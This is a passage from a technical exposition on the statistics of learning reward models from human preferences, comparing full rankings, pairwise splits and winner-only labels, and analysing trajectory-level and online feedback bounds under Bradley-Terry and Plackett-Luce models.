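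We can do better by bounding the curvature of a whole choice at once. In a direction v, this curvature is the variance of v·φ over the remaining responses, each weighted by its chance of being picked. In the first choice, every response has at least a 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^R) chance of being picked. The variance is therefore at least vᵀΣv/(2(1 + e^R)), about half of what the ordinary minimum slope gives for pairs. The exponent falls to 2LB, and the bound on the curvature no longer shrinks as K grows.

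### Why the full likelihood is more efficient

The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If b ranks above a and a ranks above c, then b must rank above c, but the split estimator counts that as a third piece of evidence. This gives some evidence the wrong weight, though it doesn't bias the estimate in large samples, since each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model. The full likelihood uses the correct joint probability, so the large-sample variance of its estimate is never higher than the split estimator's.

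The loss is small when the responses are close. The table shows how many separate comparisons one label is equivalent to when K responses are exactly tied and each has its own score. The equivalence is based on large-sample variances, and the separate comparisons are between randomly chosen pairs of the same K responses.

| Responses K | Pairs in the ranking | Ranking, full likelihood | Ranking, split into pairs | Naming only the winner |
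|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

The split estimator needs about 6% more rankings than the full likelihood at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

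Asking people to pick only the best response, rather than rank them all, loses most of the benefit of showing more responses. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares winner-only labels with full rankings for a broader family of models, and leaves open the cases in between, such as ranking only the top few.

### Near ties inside a ranking

In the earlier example, ranking the good responses a and b reliably takes at least 15,000 comparisons with the poor response c. If annotators rank all three, every ranking includes a direct comparison of a with b, so a majority vote over 11 rankings is enough.

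If nine responses have rewards 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, the slope is 0.0003 for the top and bottom responses but 0.197 for each of the eight neighbouring pairs. The average over all 36 pairs is 0.075, more than 200 times the minimum. We can also estimate the largest gap by adding up the eight small ones. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 this way takes at most about 160 rankings, compared with 12,000 direct comparisons of the top response with the bottom one. A developer who keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking loses this advantage.

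A ranking doesn't help if it contains no near ties. For example, three responses with rewards 0, 10 and 20 would produce the same ranking almost every time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly deterministic, a tiny change in one probability can greatly change what the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models predict for other pairs. They prove that Plackett-Luce is the less sensitive of the two.

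### Do longer rankings improve the guarantees?

Neither bound of Zhu and colleagues improves as K grows, so on paper a ranking of nine responses is worth no more than one comparison. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this is true of earlier guarantees in general, and that some get worse with longer rankings. Their own algorithm repeatedly picks the set of responses with the highest average uncertainty. If every set has K responses, the leading term of its suboptimality after T rankings is of order

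d/√(KT)

up to logarithms, with no exponential factor in the parameter norm. Ranking nine responses instead of two therefore cuts the number of rankings by a factor of 4.5. Their lower bound is of order d/(K√T), which would allow a factor of 20.

The upper bound is probably closer to the truth. The information from one choice, in any direction, is a variance, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. A comparison of two tied responses at the ends of that range would give exactly this much. A ranking consists of K − 1 choices, so it can't be worth more than K − 1 ideal comparisons. (The 12.3 in the table is higher than 8 because it counts randomly chosen pairs, most of which don't involve the responses of interest.)

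*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that, on the same rankings, Lee and colleagues' method of splitting into pairs was faster and performed better in practice than the full likelihood. This weakens the case for switching to the full likelihood, though it doesn't contradict the large-sample theory, which compares only the estimators' variances.

Longer rankings also have practical limits. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. Choosing which sets to rank is hard, since 100 responses contain about 3.9 million sets of four. Thekumparampil and colleagues designed their random search for this problem. Pairwise comparison is the case of ranking K responses where K = 2.

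### Rewards that add up over time

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's movements or a model's steps in solving a problem. If each of H steps has a reward, the Bradley-Terry model for trajectories uses the difference in total reward. If the gap at each step is at most g, the total gap can reach Hg, so κ is roughly e^(Hg), which grows exponentially with H. The table uses g = 0.5, a gap at which people would choose the better of two steps only 62% of the time.

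| Steps H | Largest total gap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 150 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The worst case requires one trajectory to be better at every step. If each step's gap is 0.5 in a random direction, the total gap typically grows like √H. With 100 steps, the total gap has a standard deviation of 5, and the sigmoid's average slope is about 0.075. Comparisons between two similar policies may resemble this random case, while comparisons between a strong policy and a weak one are closer to the worst case.

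Zhu and colleagues extend their pairwise lemma by replacing each feature difference with the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. The printed lemma gives

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2HLB))

which is always at least 1/3, although no slope of the sigmoid exceeds 1/4. The proof has the missing term e^(2HLB) in the denominator. With ten steps and 2LB = 0.5, the correct γ is 1/150, so the guarantee needs about 22,600 times d/ε² comparisons, ignoring constants. Their theorem for pessimistic MLE then carries over if the learner knows how actions lead to new states. A language model that writes one token at a time meets this condition, because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token.

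They also consider demonstrations, where a person shows one trajectory and the model treats it as the winner among all possible trajectories. Their error bound for this case is proportional to the number of possible trajectories, which is already 1,024 for ten steps with two possible actions at each step.

### Comparing single actions by their long-run value

Annotators can instead compare two actions in the same state by Q*, the total reward each would lead to if every later action were optimal. If Q* is linear in the features, Zhu and colleagues' pairwise lemma applies unchanged, with no H in the exponent.

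The horizon can still matter through the size of Q*, but the gap in Q* between two actions is only the return lost from one mistake. In the ten-step example, a bad action lowers the return by about 0.5 if the agent can recover at the next step, but it can lower the return by 5 if it ruins the rest of the trajectory. In that case, the comparison is as saturated as one between whole trajectories.

This kind of feedback is harder for annotators to give, because they have to imagine how an ideal agent would continue. It also makes pessimism harder, because judging a policy by its worst case requires a lower bound on the value of following that policy, and the labels give information only about optimal continuations. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a guarantee for the greedy policy when the data cover every direction well, but leave the case of poor coverage open.

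### Does feedback on the whole trajectory make coverage harder?

A label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify which step was good. A fitted reward could be too high at one step and too low at another, with the errors cancelling on every trajectory in the data but not on those of a new policy. Earlier analyses, including one by Zhan and colleagues, therefore measure how well the data cover whole trajectories. Suppose that in the data, one of two actions is chosen with equal probability at each of ten steps, the state records only the step number, and the target policy always takes the first action. The target policy's trajectory is 1,024 times as likely under that policy as in the data, but each of its state-action pairs is only twice as likely.

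Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the smaller ratio is enough, up to powers of H. If the data visit a state often, they combine many different beginnings with many different endings there. Errors can cancel across all these combinations only if the total error up to that state is nearly constant, so a new policy that passes through well-covered states can't accumulate a large error. For total rewards between 0 and R, their bound on the average error in the total reward gap is of order

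H^(3/2) · R·e^(2R) · sqrt(C·log(N/δ)/n)

where C is the largest ratio for a state-action pair and N is the number of candidates.

The improvement in coverage largely disappears for language models that generate text token by token. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering state-action pairs is as hard as covering trajectories in this case, because each state contains all the text so far.

They also call the exponential dependence on the reward range "a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that it appears throughout the literature. As with χPO, the exponent in their bound is larger than necessary, because κ, which is about e^R, could replace e^(2R) when the rewards are explicit.

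*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for learners that observe each trajectory's total reward as a number. Seeing only the total instead of each step's reward adds one factor of the horizon H to the bounds. The larger penalty in the preference bounds comes from the sigmoid.

### Learning from trajectories online

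Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect its own trajectories. To work out which steps matter, it follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, for every h from 1 to H. In the preference version, an annotator compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy.

Total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a multiplier inside the sigmoid sets the largest gap, R. The number of comparisons is of order

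C_cov · H³ · log N/ε²

up to logarithms and what the theorem calls a constant depending on the multiplier. Here C_cov measures how well a single distribution of states and actions could cover all policies. The appendix gives the constant as 4e^(2R)/R², which is about 3,500 at R = 5 and 19 million at R = 10. Since ε is measured on the scale from 0 to 1, dividing by R² only converts it to the usual scale of gaps. On that scale the factor is 4e^(2R), or about 4κ².

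Fan Chen and colleagues conclude that preferences allow the same statistical efficiency as observed total rewards, but this holds only if R is treated as fixed. If the range of rewards per step is fixed instead, R grows with the horizon H, and the hidden constant grows exponentially with H. The fixed opponent also creates the same risk of saturation as in XPO.

They also show that feedback on totals can be exponentially harder to learn from than feedback on each step, even when all gaps are small. In their construction, the learner first picks one of many unit vectors in d dimensions, and one of them, v, is best. The first step's reward contains a term that rises steadily as the chosen vector gets closer to v, and the second step's reward contains the same term with the opposite sign. A learner that sees both rewards can use this term to search for v and needs about d²/ε² trajectories. The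 two terms cancel in the total, so the expected total is 7/9 for v and 2/3 for every other choice.

The learner must therefore try the vectors almost one at a time, and their number grows like 1.5^(d/2), which is about 25,000 at d = 50. The theorem covers feedback given as numerical totals, but comparisons would not help, because any two trajectories that don't start with v are exactly tied. The labels for these pairs carry no information about where v is, even though the sigmoid is steepest at a tie.
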